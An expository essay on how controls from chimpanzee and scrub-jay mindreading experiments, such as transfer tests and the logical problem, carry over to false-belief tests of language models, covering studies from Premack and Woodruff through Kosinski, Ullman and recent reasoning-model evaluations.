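# Controls from animal mindreading experiments in tests of whether language models track what others know

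## What it means to track what another agent knows

Mindreading, also called theory of mind, is the capacity to represent what another agent sees, knows, believes or wants. Psychologists have looked for it in chimpanzees since the 1970s, and researchers now look for it in language models too. Much of the work in both fields uses a version of the same scene. Ruth puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is out, a colleague moves the keys to a coat pocket. Then Ruth comes back for them. The correct prediction is that she will search the drawer. An ape that has watched the scene may look towards the drawer before Ruth gets there, and a language model that has read it as a story may answer "the drawer".

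A right answer here has at least two possible causes. The subject may represent Ruth's knowledge state, meaning what she knows, does not know or wrongly believes at that moment. In this case, she missed the move, so she still thinks the keys are in the drawer. Or the subject may have learned that people return to where they last handled an object, and may expect Ruth at the drawer without representing anything about her mind. This would be an associative shortcut, a learned link from an observable cue to a response that gives right answers. The scene is a false-belief test, which checks whether the subject expects an agent to act on an outdated or mistaken belief. Passing it shows that the subject's expectation was correct, but doesn't show which process produced that expectation.

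A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing, its training text, to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, such as a question, a story or the conversation so far. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering or acting. When a language model reads about Ruth, the observable cues are words, and stories about moved objects and mistaken people are common in training text. The model can answer by tracking what Ruth knows through the story or by matching familiar wording. Language models now pass many written false-belief tests, but researchers disagree about how they do it.

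### Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states are not directly observable and a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

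The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with a long history of laboratory training. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas. The bananas were too high, outside the bars, or blocked by a box, which in one version was weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer froze the tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one showing the actor carrying out the solution, and left the room to avoid cueing her. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

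Premack and Woodruff favored the interpretation that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they acknowledged that the result did not prove it. They could rule out simple picture-matching, because the same objects appeared in every scene. Association was harder to rule out, because Sarah had spent years reaching for and climbing on things and may just have picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence. She may also have chosen what she would do in the actor's place, which requires attributing a purpose to the actor but not knowledge. Premack and Woodruff proposed testing this last possibility by changing the actor. If Sarah's choices depended on who was in the cage, she could not simply be choosing what she would do herself.

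Three philosophers who commented on the paper, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, found a more general difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) traces through the later research. When the subject and the agent know the same thing, the subject can predict what the agent will do from its own knowledge, without attributing any to the agent. A test therefore needs a case where the two differ, such as one where the agent has a false belief. In Dennett's proposed test, chimpanzees watch an experimenter leave the key to a banana locker in one box, then watch "Sneaky Pete" move it to another. The test is whether they expect the experimenter to go to the original box. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave children a test of this kind in 1983, and children typically begin to pass between the ages of four and six. Children can answer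 in words but apes cannot, so researchers first had to find another sign of what an ape expects.

### What a successful subject may be doing

The most demanding possibility is full mindreading, in which the subject represents beliefs as beliefs. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2014) describes it in *Animal mindreading* as a mental representation of a mental representation. For example, a subject that knows the food is in the blue container thinks of someone else, "He believes the food is in the red container." The subject then represents both an attitude (believing) and a proposition (that the food is in the red container).

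Representing beliefs is cognitively demanding, because beliefs can be about other beliefs, to any depth, and they interact with desires and with each other in ways nobody can fully codify. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, the philosopher Butterfill and the psychologist Apperly (2013) therefore asked what simpler thing a subject could represent that would still let it track beliefs within limits. They compare this to avoiding toxins. Someone with no conception of toxins can avoid most poisonous food by treating whatever smells foul as dangerous. She represents smell, but her habit works because of facts about toxicity, and in that sense she tracks toxicity. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether belief also has "something like an odour".

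Minimal theory of mind consists of four principles. None is strictly true, but they only have to work often enough to be useful.

1. Bodily movements form units directed to goals. A goal is just an outcome that movements of this type have brought about in the past, where that fact is part of why they occur now. Spotting one takes no concept of intention. Ruth's walk across the room and her outstretched hand are directed to getting the keys.
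2. An agent cannot direct an action at an object she has not encountered. She encounters whatever is in her field, roughly the objects that are close enough, well enough lit and free of opaque barriers, given the way she is facing. A visitor who never came across the keys will not come back for them.
3. An agent registers an object at the place where she last encountered it, and nowhere else. Her action on the object succeeds only if that registration is correct. Ruth registers the keys in the drawer. They are in the coat, so she will fail.
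4. When an agent acts on an object, she acts as if it were where she registers it. Ruth will go to the drawer.

Principle 3 predicts only that Ruth will come away without her keys. Principle 4 also predicts where she will look, so a subject using it can pass many false-belief tests. Like belief, registration can be wrong and influences action whatever the agent's goal. But it is only a relation between an agent, an object and a place. It has no propositional content, and nobody can register a thing that never existed.

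A subject may also manage without representing mental states or even stand-ins for them. One way is to use a behaviour rule, a generalisation about what agents do in given visible circumstances. Heyes quotes one from Perner that covers Ruth's case exactly: if a person looks at an object going into one location, does not look when it moves to a second, and is to get the object, the person will go to the first location. Heyes thinks researchers rely too much on such rules, which they tend to invent from common sense without independent evidence that any animal uses them. She points instead to submentalising, her name for general processes of attention, memory and learning that give the appearance of mindreading. For example, seeing Ruth again may remind the subject of the place where she and the keys last appeared together, as any familiar sight can bring back what went with it, without the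 subject using a rule about agents.

One finding about scrub-jays, birds that hide food and steal each other's stores, has at least three possible explanations. Jays hid some food in front of one competitor and some in front of another. When they later recovered food with the first competitor watching, they preferred to dig up and re-hide what that bird had seen them hide, and left the rest alone. The experimenters proposed that jays attribute knowledge to competitors. Critics proposed that jays follow a rule, roughly to move food away from any site they used while the present competitor was there. Butterfill and Apperly point out that a jay tracking registrations would behave the same way, though they do not claim that jays track registrations.

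The distinction between minimal mindreading and behaviour rules is in doubt. Heyes observes that encountering and registering are defined by visible relations between agents, objects and places, so all four principles could be rewritten as conditional statements about behaviour. Butterfill and Apperly reasonably answer that a registration is a single state that many different observations can establish and that bears on every action the agent takes towards the object, whereas Perner's rule covers one kind of episode. Whether a subject has such a general state or many separate rules is at least partly a question for experiment.

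### Evidence that would separate them

Subjects capable of full mindreading should respond differently to mistakes about identity than subjects capable only of minimal mindreading. Suppose Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore, and Charly is in fact Samantha. Mitch may not believe that Samantha is in Baltimore, because he may not know they are the same person. But if Mitch *registers* Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, because registration relates him to the person regardless of the name. A subject that can track only registrations should therefore be unable to make sense of Mitch searching for Samantha elsewhere. Butterfill and Apperly call this a signature limit and designed a test of it for infants, using a puppet that looks like one person from one angle and like someone else from another. An onlooker who has seen both faces at different times has reason to think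 there are two puppets. If the onlooker still reaches behind a screen after the only puppet has left, a subject that can ascribe the mistake should not be surprised.

To tell minimal mindreading from behaviour rules, the same authors suggest asking why Ruth went to the drawer. A subject that cites what she thought, or where she last saw the keys, has gone beyond rules about behaviour. For animals, they suggest indirect measures. Representing what someone else has encountered should sometimes interfere with a subject's own judgements about where things are, while representing only behaviour should not. Personal experience may matter too. Jays that had stolen food later re-hid what another bird had watched them store, while jays that had never stolen did little re-hiding. A fixed rule about visible competitors does not easily explain this difference, since both groups had seen the same thing.

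If success comes from submentalising, that is, from general processes of attention and memory, it should depend on colours, shapes, movements and how closely one context matches the next. It should also occur where mindreading is impossible, because general processes require neither an agent in the scene nor a socially clever subject.

Some of this evidence is weaker when it comes from a language model. People ordinarily explain such a story by saying "because she thinks they are still there," and plots about secret identities are common in print. A model's fluent explanation, or its correct answer to a familiar identity puzzle, therefore has the same two possible causes as its answer about the drawer. Unfamiliar cases matter more for models than for jays and are harder to construct, because models, unlike jays, are trained on the literature.

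### The state of the dispute

Thirty-five years after Premack and Woodruff, Heyes found "nothing resembling a consensus" on whether any animal can ascribe any mental state. She blamed unclear theory as much as weak experiments. Researchers had moved from asking about false belief to asking about "seeing" and "knowing" in some looser sense, without defining it. She discussed four controls that researchers can adapt to language models: transfer tests, inanimate controls, species comparisons and the goggles test.

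Defenders of animal mindreading respond by pointing to the breadth of the evidence. Krupenye and Call, in *Theory of mind in animals*, report that many researchers find a single mechanism more parsimonious than the many separate rules needed to explain every successful experiment. They also acknowledge several studies in which apes tracked what others had seen but failed to exploit a competitor's or partner's false belief.

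In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues got a different result by recording where apes looked while watching films. In one film, a man dressed as a gorilla hit another man and hid in one of two haystacks. While the victim was away fetching a pole, the attacker moved to the other haystack and then left. Across this film and a second one with a hidden stone, the apes tended to look first at the place where the returning man would wrongly expect to find his target. The design followed studies of infants, and other laboratories have since failed to replicate several of those studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described the field as at an impasse in December 2024.

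A newer experiment tested whether bonobos track a partner's ignorance rather than a false belief. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, found that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and sooner, when a helpful human had not seen where it went. Within months, Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objected that the practice trials had taught the bonobos that a human who watched the hiding would hand over the food without any pointing. When a screen had blocked the human's view, not pointing got them the food only a third of the time. Ordinary reward learning could therefore produce the whole pattern.

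Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, distinguished representing that someone does not know something from having no representation of what they know. For example, a prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window will point to the key outside without any view about what the stranger knows. To show that bonobos represent ignorance, an experimenter would need to show that they make predictions from it, such as that an ignorant person will look for information or is unlikely to pick the right hiding place out of fifty on the first try. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, granted that their experiment alone could not rule out that the bonobos had no representation of what their partner knew, but they thought the wider evidence on apes favoured their own interpretation. The distinction also applies to language models, since a model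 that explains everything to everyone will often suit an ignorant user without representing that user's ignorance.

The question is still unsettled. *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026) re-examines the evidence that primates attribute knowledge but not belief, finds it more consistent with their attributing both, and calls for further research. Even the children's test is in dispute. Children who have just begun to pass it start to fail trivial versions in which the agent's belief is true. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) focuses on this oddity in a reply to the psychologist William Fabricius, who holds that children of four to six have no concept of belief, only a rule that people with full perceptual access to a scene succeed and everyone else fails. Ruth has two places to look, so a child using that rule would answer that she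 will look in the drawer. The reply defends the usual view that these children understand belief, and attributes their failures on the true-belief versions to questions so obvious that they confuse the children.

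## How learned cues can look like mindreading in animals

Children can do well on the false-belief test by using a rule about who had a full view of the scene, and chimpanzees can do the same on their own tests with cruder rules. Heyes tells the history of the field through three experiments from 1979, 1990 and 2001. In each, chimpanzees behaved much as if they understood what someone else knew or believed, but they could have done this by using something they could see.

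### Trainers in green and white

Guy Woodruff and David Premack tested whether chimpanzees can deceive, meaning act so that someone forms a false belief. In their 1979 experiment, a chimpanzee watched food go into one of two containers, both out of its reach. Then a trainer came in, having been told to search whichever container the chimpanzee seemed to indicate by pointing, looking or turning its body. A cooperative trainer, dressed in green, handed over any food he found. A competitive trainer, dressed in white, kept it, so the chimpanzee did well only if he searched the empty container.

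*Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) describes an experiment in which all four chimpanzees came to indicate the full container to a trainer dressed in green and an empty one to a trainer dressed in white, which took them 120 trials. This was deception in its effect, but the chimpanzees need not have intended the white trainer to believe anything. They could have relied on the colour of the clothes, because pointing at the empty container was rewarded when the trainer wore white and pointing at the full one was rewarded when the trainer wore green. Premack himself later accepted that the result was not evidence of intentional deception. Because the colour always matched the trainer's role, the experiment needed further trials in which the chimpanzees could not choose correctly from the clothes alone.

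### The Knower and the Guesser

Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen (1990), in *Inferences about guessing and knowing by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, controlled for the people's appearance by having two people swap roles at random from trial to trial. The Knower hid food in one of four cups, behind a screen that let the chimpanzee see who was hiding the food but not which cup it went into. The Guesser waited outside and came back afterwards. Then the Knower pointed at the right cup and the Guesser pointed at one of the other three. The chimpanzee could search one cup and keep whatever was in it. Two of the four chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower.

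These two chimpanzees may have understood that the Knower had seen where the food went, or they may have learned to follow whoever had been in the room. Povinelli and colleagues recognised this and added a transfer test, which introduces new cues after training to find out what the animals were responding to. Both people now stayed in the room while a third person hid the food, but the Guesser had a paper bag over his head, so only the Knower could see where it went. A chimpanzee that had been following whoever was present should have dropped to chance, while one that cared about who could see should have kept choosing the Knower as often as before.

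Psychologists in other areas had long relied on this combination of training and transfer. When an animal prefers one option to another, any difference it can detect between them is a possible reason for the preference. A well-chosen transfer test removes some of those differences and keeps others, and a series of such tests can narrow down the possible reasons. Researchers use the same logic when they alter familiar stories before giving them to a language model.

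Over 30 transfer trials the chimpanzees chose the Knower's cup more often than the Guesser's, about as accurately as at the end of training. But a later analysis, which Povinelli reported in a reply to Heyes, showed that they had performed at chance in the first five trials. They were still earning food for choosing the Knower's cup, so they could learn during the test. An animal that guessed for five trials and then followed the Knower four times in five would get 22 or 23 right out of 30, which looks like solid transfer. The chimpanzees may have used who was in the room as a cue in training and then learned to use who had no bag on during the test, without understanding why either cue worked. Povinelli and his colleagues came to agree that the experiment was not compelling evidence of mindreading.

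It is not compelling evidence of the opposite either. An animal with a true success rate of 80 per cent will get three or fewer of five trials right about a quarter of the time. An animal that understands seeing may also need a few trials to discover that the rewards depend on seeing, a point Heyes makes about some related experiments. Still, any evidence of prior understanding from a transfer test has to come mostly from the earliest trials, before feedback can teach the animal the new cue.

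### How a learned response reaches a new cue

Even if the chimpanzees had followed the Knower from the first transfer trial, they might still have been relying on learned cues. Associative learning, in which an animal learns that one event goes with another, can affect responses to events that were never part of the training. Heyes describes two ways this can happen, using an imaginary chimpanzee called Arthur.

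Arthur, a chimpanzee, often competes for food with a dominant chimpanzee, B. Sometimes Arthur has seen B hide food at a certain spot, and at other times he has seen B watch a third chimpanzee, C, hide food there. Arthur has tried for the food and failed in both situations, and he is now slow to approach the spot after seeing either one. In the test, he sees B watching C, who keeps glancing at the spot. Arthur has never tried and failed to get food after a scene like this, yet he is still slow to approach. The psychologist Andrew Whiten had proposed that success with new cues would show that an animal attributes knowledge, because one hidden variable ("B knows") would link all the scenes to Arthur's caution.

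Heyes objects that Arthur could slow down without that variable. One possibility is stimulus generalisation, which means responding to a new stimulus as one would to a similar familiar one. C glancing at the spot looks much like C hiding food there, because the same animals are present and C is facing the same way.

The other possibility is mediated conditioning, which does not need any resemblance:

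1. An animal that hides food tends to glance at the place before and after. Arthur has therefore seen glancing and hiding together many times, and each now brings the other to mind.
2. One day he sees C hide food while B looks on. The sight of hiding also calls up a memory of glancing.
3. Arthur tries for the food and fails. He links the failure to the hiding he saw and also to the glancing he only remembered.
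4. In the test he sees glancing alone, and he already associates it with failure.

Rats learn in this indirect way. In the usual demonstration, a rat first experiences a tone and a light together, with no consequence. The experimenter then pairs the light with a shock. When the tone later sounds by itself, the rat shows fear, although the tone was never paired with the shock.

The paper bag in the 1990 experiment shows how easily a new cue can resemble an old one. The chimpanzee can't see the Guesser's face while the food is being hidden, whether he has a bag over his head or is out of the room. A chimpanzee that had learned to follow the person whose face was visible during the hiding could therefore have passed the bag test from the first trial. To rule this out, a transfer test needs a cue that looks unlike the old ones and that the animal has never seen alongside them. That is hard to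 guarantee with an adult chimpanzee, because nobody has fully recorded its history. Both explanations can still be tested, however. If Arthur is generalising, he should become less cautious as the test scene looks less like the familiar ones. If his caution comes from mediated conditioning, it should depend on whether he has seen the two cues together, or each with the same outcome.

### A rival behind the door

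Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, thought the problem was partly the experimental situation, since chimpanzees compete for food and rarely have anyone point it out to them. The animals in the 1990 experiment had also needed scores of trials with feedback, and later attempts to repeat the result had failed. The new experiment therefore used no training and had chimpanzees compete with each other for food.

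A subordinate chimpanzee waited at one end of a row of three cages and a dominant one at the other. In the middle cage stood two opaque barriers, and an experimenter placed a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of them. The subordinate always watched. What varied was the dominant's door:

- In the uninformed condition the door was shut, so the dominant saw nothing.
- In the misinformed condition the door was ajar while the fruit went behind one barrier, then shut while the experimenter moved it to the other.
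- In the matching control conditions the dominant saw everything, including any move.

The experimenters then shut the dominant's door in every condition and gave the subordinate a head start. At the moment of choice, the subordinate always saw two barriers, a piece of fruit and a closed door. The conditions differed only in what had happened earlier.

Subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant had not seen where it ended up. In some trials with an informed dominant, they stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, staring at the closed door. In a second experiment, one dominant watched the hiding, and the experimenters then either left her in place or replaced her with another who had seen nothing. Subordinates got more fruit when she was replaced. Their performance did not change detectably over the sessions, which Hare and colleagues took as evidence against learning.

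But this is evidence only against learning during the experiment. The subordinates were mostly adults with years of experience competing for food. Heyes points out that they may simply have known that a rival who is visible when food is hidden tends to end up with it. The tendency to use that cue could be learned earlier, inferred or partly innate. The cue would also explain the result of the swap, because the replacement rival had not been visible when the food was hidden.

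Hare and colleagues considered another cue: a watching dominant might have put subordinates off by looking threatening. They rejected this explanation because subordinates had also seen a watching dominant in the misinformed condition, yet got more fruit there than in its control. In an earlier study, they had also found no sign that a dominant's behaviour towards hidden food kept subordinates away from the place.

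Hare and colleagues' main measure, how much fruit a subordinate gets, weakens this argument because it also depends on the dominant, which can reach the fruit faster if it knows where it is. Whether the subordinate goes forward at all is a better guide to what it expects. On that measure, Hare and colleagues found a significant difference between the uninformed condition and its control. The differences in the misinformed comparison and the swap experiment were in the predicted direction but not significant, with only eight or nine subordinates in each experiment. The uninformed comparison therefore provides the best evidence about the subordinates' own decisions, but it is also the one that intimidation could explain, as Hare and colleagues acknowledge.

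A third experiment used two pieces of fruit, and in the key conditions the dominant knew where only one was. Subordinates showed no preference for the piece the dominant didn't know about. Hare and colleagues attributed this to a new tactic among the dominants, which in about a third of trials just followed the subordinate to whichever barrier it chose. If that happens often, what the dominant saw hardly matters. The explanation is reasonable, but the study still has no positive result on an active choice between a piece the rival knew about and one it didn't. Povinelli's laboratory also had difficulty replicating results from the competition set-up.

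### The logical problem

By then, Daniel Povinelli had gone from enthusiast to sceptic. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued that better controls would not help, because the kind of experiment was itself at fault. Their argument is now known as the logical problem.

They did not claim that chimpanzees are simple creatures running on stimulus and response. On their view a chimpanzee sorts behaviour into abstract categories, such as "threat display" for pursed lips and bristling hair, and predicts what usually follows. The question is whether it also thinks about mental states. A mindreading chimpanzee has to infer those from behaviour. It must first notice that the rival was facing the food, and only then can it conclude that the rival saw the food and knows where it is. But a chimpanzee that has noticed the rival facing the food may already have all it needs to predict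 what the rival will do. *Snipping or Editing?*, a paper on simplicity in this debate, gives the philosopher Elliott Sober's version of the two hypotheses as causal chains, which in slightly fuller words run:

- **Mindreading:** dominant's behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind → subordinate's behaviour
- **Behaviour reading:** dominant's behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → subordinate's behaviour

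The mindreading and behaviour-rule explanations start from the same cues and predict the same behaviour. Any cue that could show a chimpanzee that a rival knows something could therefore trigger a behaviour rule directly. In the swap experiment, for instance, the subordinate could reason that a rival who was present and facing the food will probably go after it, while one who was not present probably won't. Povinelli and Vonk write that "control will chase control with no end in sight", since a further control would only add another cue for a rule to use.

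The shorter chain is simpler, but Heyes had already argued that simplicity cannot settle the matter in either direction without some reason to think that nature took the simpler route in this case.

Povinelli and Vonk also argued that success is hardest to interpret in natural settings, because evolution and experience are most likely to have given chimpanzees specialised behaviour rules for the situations that matter most to them, such as competing for food. They recommended instead an arbitrary cue whose effect the animal knows only from its own experience, as in the goggles test. But two decades after his book *Folk Physics for Apes*, Povinelli wrote that his earlier optimism about experiments on higher-order thinking in animals "requires considerable dampening". Other sceptics have also proposed experiments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fellow sceptics have sometimes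 found a logical problem in a design before anyone had run it.

### Does the problem need solving?

Heyes agrees with the sceptics that the existing evidence is weak, but she doesn't think the problem is a logical one. If it were, she argues, no experiment could solve it, yet the people who raise it keep proposing experiments to do so. She regards it as ordinary underdetermination, the fact that more than one theory can always fit a given body of evidence. This is true in every science, and scientists take seriously only the rival theories that have some independent support. Students of animal navigation, for example, compare the idea of a mental map with scent trails, landmarks and dead reckoning, which researchers discovered largely by experiment, rather than with one catch-all alternative.

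This standard distinguishes the three experiments quite well. Animals can clearly learn to point one way for white clothes and another way for green, and the 1979 chimpanzees had 120 trials to learn this. The record of the first five transfer trials supports the bag rule. The rule about visible rivals is also plausible but has less support, because nobody has documented the experiences from which those particular chimpanzees would have learned it.

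Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, describes sceptics as reasoning that the mindreading hypothesis lacks support in so far as somebody can offer another explanation of the results, a view she disputes. *There is no special problem of mindreading in nonhuman animals*, also by Halina, identifies the logical problem as a version of the theoretician's dilemma, a general puzzle in the philosophy of science. If a theory uses something unobservable to connect one set of observations with another, one could in principle connect the observations directly and drop the unobservable thing. The same reasoning would remove electrons from physics. Physicists can have evidence for electrons without first resolving the dilemma, and Halina thinks the same is true of comparative psychologists and mindreading. Psychologists can vary the circumstances so widely that no single observable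 feature is common to all the cases in which the animal responds correctly.

Call (2001) had already argued that cues alone could not explain the variety of animals' social behaviour. Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, made the fullest case based on that variety, listing sixteen kinds of finding on what chimpanzees understand about seeing and knowing. In one experiment, a chimpanzee could steal food from a human in a booth by reaching through either a clear tunnel or an opaque one. The chimpanzee could not see the human in either case, so it could not use the human's gaze as a cue. It still reached more often through the opaque tunnel, where the human could not see its arm. In another version, the human had her head down, and one tunnel had a noisy door while the other had a silent one. Chimpanzees that had learned about the doors in a different context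 preferred the silent one from the first trials.

Call and Tomasello concede that a sceptic can invent a behaviour rule to explain almost any single experiment. But explaining all of the experiments this way takes many rules, and there is no direct evidence that the chimpanzees had the experiences needed to learn them. Call and Tomasello add that, because many of the chimpanzee studies closely follow infant studies, a sceptic who reasons this way would also have to deny that human infants have any understanding of perception or knowledge, though some sceptics would accept that.

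Call and Tomasello's case is stronger than any one of the three experiments, but it depends on whether the findings converge. Heyes had warned that collecting more ambiguous results does not make them less ambiguous. Three animals might each steal food from another, one when its victim is lying back, one when the victim is sexually excited and one when the victim has run off after something. An observer may see the same intention to deceive in all three, even though each animal has only learned to respond to a different cue. For the findings to converge, Heyes says, mindreading must explain each of them better than the alternatives do.

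That seems too strict, because evidence can add up even when no single piece is decisive. Suppose sixteen findings each need a separate rule, and chimpanzees are 90 per cent likely to have each rule. If the rules are independent, the chance that they have all sixteen is below one in five. But the rules may well not be independent. An animal that learns quickly and has a busy social life could have picked up most of them, including that noise makes others look round and that an arm in the open gets noticed. If so, the sixteen findings are much weaker evidence for mindreading than they would be if the rules were independent.

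## Changing the cues in stories given to language models

In tests of language models, altered stories take the place of transfer tests. Testers need them because few people outside the companies that build the models know exactly what is in the training text.

One alteration keeps the familiar wording but changes what the character can know. Ruth still puts her keys in the drawer and leaves, and her colleague still moves them to the coat, but this time Ruth watches through a window. The right answer is now the coat, and a model that matches familiar wording will probably still answer "the drawer". Another alteration keeps the character's knowledge the same but changes the wording, such as by replacing the keys and the drawer with a violin and a ship's locker. The owner will still look where she left the violin, but a model that depends on the usual words may no longer answer correctly.

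These tests have one advantage over the paper-bag test, in which the chimpanzees could learn from one trial to the next. A model that gets each question in a new conversation can't learn from earlier questions.

### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave models forty new false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training text came from before September 2021, so it is unlikely to have included these exact stories. Half the tasks followed the pattern of Ruth's keys. The other half used a container with a misleading label. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, doesn't look inside and reads the label. The model then completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and another about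 what she tells a friend she has found. The right answers are popcorn and chocolate. The story uses both words equally often, so a model can't get the right answers by repeating the more frequent one.

In the first version of the study, from February 2023, OpenAI's davinci-003, then a recent model, solved 90 per cent of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

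The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed two of the tasks so that the character should no longer be mistaken. In the best-known change, the bag is transparent plastic and Sam can see the popcorn, yet the model gave "chocolate" a 95 per cent probability as what she believes is inside. It gave similar answers when Sam could not read (98 per cent), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label (97 per cent), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87 per cent). In another story, Mark moved a cat from a basket to a box while John was out. Asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model chose the basket with 99 per cent probability.

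The result was less clear when Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag and the model was asked what she "loves eating". It favoured popcorn by 58 per cent to 36. Ullman had reported chocolate in an earlier draft, and traced the difference to an extra space in the prompt. A single example is weak evidence for either side if an extra space can change the answer.

Ullman and Kosinski disagreed about how much a few failures should count. Ullman compared the model to a machine that answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails on 213 × 261. The machine averages above 99 per cent but has not learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that a handful of examples from two tasks cannot show how often a model fails, and that the model might have failed because it did not understand transparency. Ullman is right that an average can hide an informative failure, but a failure is informative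 only if nothing else in the altered story caused it.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested the alterations on a larger scale, with 183 questions about 40 stories, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 97.5 per cent on standard stories about a moved object, but 0 when the containers were transparent and 0 when the object sat on top of them in plain view. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7 and 71.4 per cent on those two alterations. Newer models had improved on the standard stories but become worse on the altered ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this may be because people rarely write down the obvious, such as that someone who sees a cat believes it is there, so a model may learn to predict a surprise.

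Kosinski reworded the tasks and added three true-belief controls to each. For example, Sam might look inside the bag or hear from a cousin what it contains. Each scenario also had a reversed version with the two objects or places swapped. Each task therefore had eight scenarios with two questions each, and a model had to answer all sixteen questions correctly to get credit. The score of davinci-003 fell from 90 per cent to 60 after the rewording and to 20 with the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 per cent, level with that of six-year-old children.

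GPT-4's score of 75 per cent in Kosinski's study is compatible with its scores of zero in the other study, because Kosinski's controls state what the character has seen or heard, while the stories with transparent containers require the reader to infer it. When Shapira and colleagues had someone tell the character about the move, GPT-4 scored 83.3 per cent.

### Why each story needs matched versions

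Suppose a model ignores what the character sees and uses only the rule "whoever left the room expects the old location, and whoever stayed expects the new one". It would score 100 per cent on standard stories, where the character leaves and misses the move, and 0 on stories where the absent character watches through a window. On a test with 90 standard stories and 10 window stories, it would score 90 per cent.

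The solution is to write several versions of each story, or cells, that differ as little as possible except in what the character can know or what happens to the object. The table shows five versions of Ruth's story and the answers that three shortcuts would give. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Version | Right answer | Whoever left expects the old location | Everyone knows the true location | Whoever is in the room or at the window knows |
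|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth leaves and misses the move | drawer | drawer | **coat** | drawer |
| Ruth leaves but watches the move through the window | coat | **drawer** | coat | coat |
| Ruth stays and watches the move | coat | coat | coat | coat |
| Ruth leaves; her colleague takes the keys out and puts them back | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Ruth leaves and stands at the window with her back to it during the move | drawer | drawer | **coat** | **coat** |
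| Average score | | 80% | 60% | 80% |

If the model gets credit only for answering all five versions correctly, each shortcut scores 0. Random guessing between the two places would get all five right once in 32 attempts, on average. Reversed versions, in which the keys start in the coat, would also detect a model that tends to answer "drawer" whatever the story says.

Strict scoring treats an occasional slip like a systematic error. A model that answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 44 per cent of Kosinski's sixteen-question tasks. Researchers therefore need to report the score for each version as well. If a model tracks what others know but sometimes slips, its errors should appear in every version rather than in the particular ones where a shortcut fails.

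A perfect score on these versions also wouldn't prove that a model tracks what others know. A model could pass all five with the rule "whoever was facing the keys when they moved expects the new location". The logical problem from the animal debate applies here too, because matched versions can rule out the shortcuts their designer thought of but may leave others.

A model may answer correctly without using any information about the characters, by repeating the place the story mentioned last or copying the only candidate answer in the text. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) controls for both shortcuts by shuffling the order of clauses and including two possible answers in each item. In a test of what one character thinks another believes, a small model scored 94 per cent when the text contained only one possible answer and 28 per cent when it contained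 two, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Do reasoning models hold up better?

Since the early dispute, developers have trained models to write reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether such models still answer correctly when stories are changed as Ullman changed them. Because the original items had been public for years, the researchers wrote new stories on the same principles, including one about a see-through cardboard shoe box labelled "nike shoes" with toys inside. They tested GPT-5, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude, which they ran with and without reasoning. An answer with correct reasoning received full marks, and a nearly correct one received half.

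Their scores cover seven of Ullman's eight alterations. Grouping them by what the character relies on, and averaging within each group, gives:

| Model | Misleading label or unreadable sign | Object in plain view | Phone call about the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude without reasoning | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
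| R1 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Reasoning helped Claude with the stories about labels and phone calls. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the misleading label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, then reversed itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the ability was already there and that reasoning makes a model use it more reliably. The comparison is small, with one story per alteration, and they gave half marks for reversals, which strict scoring would count as failures.

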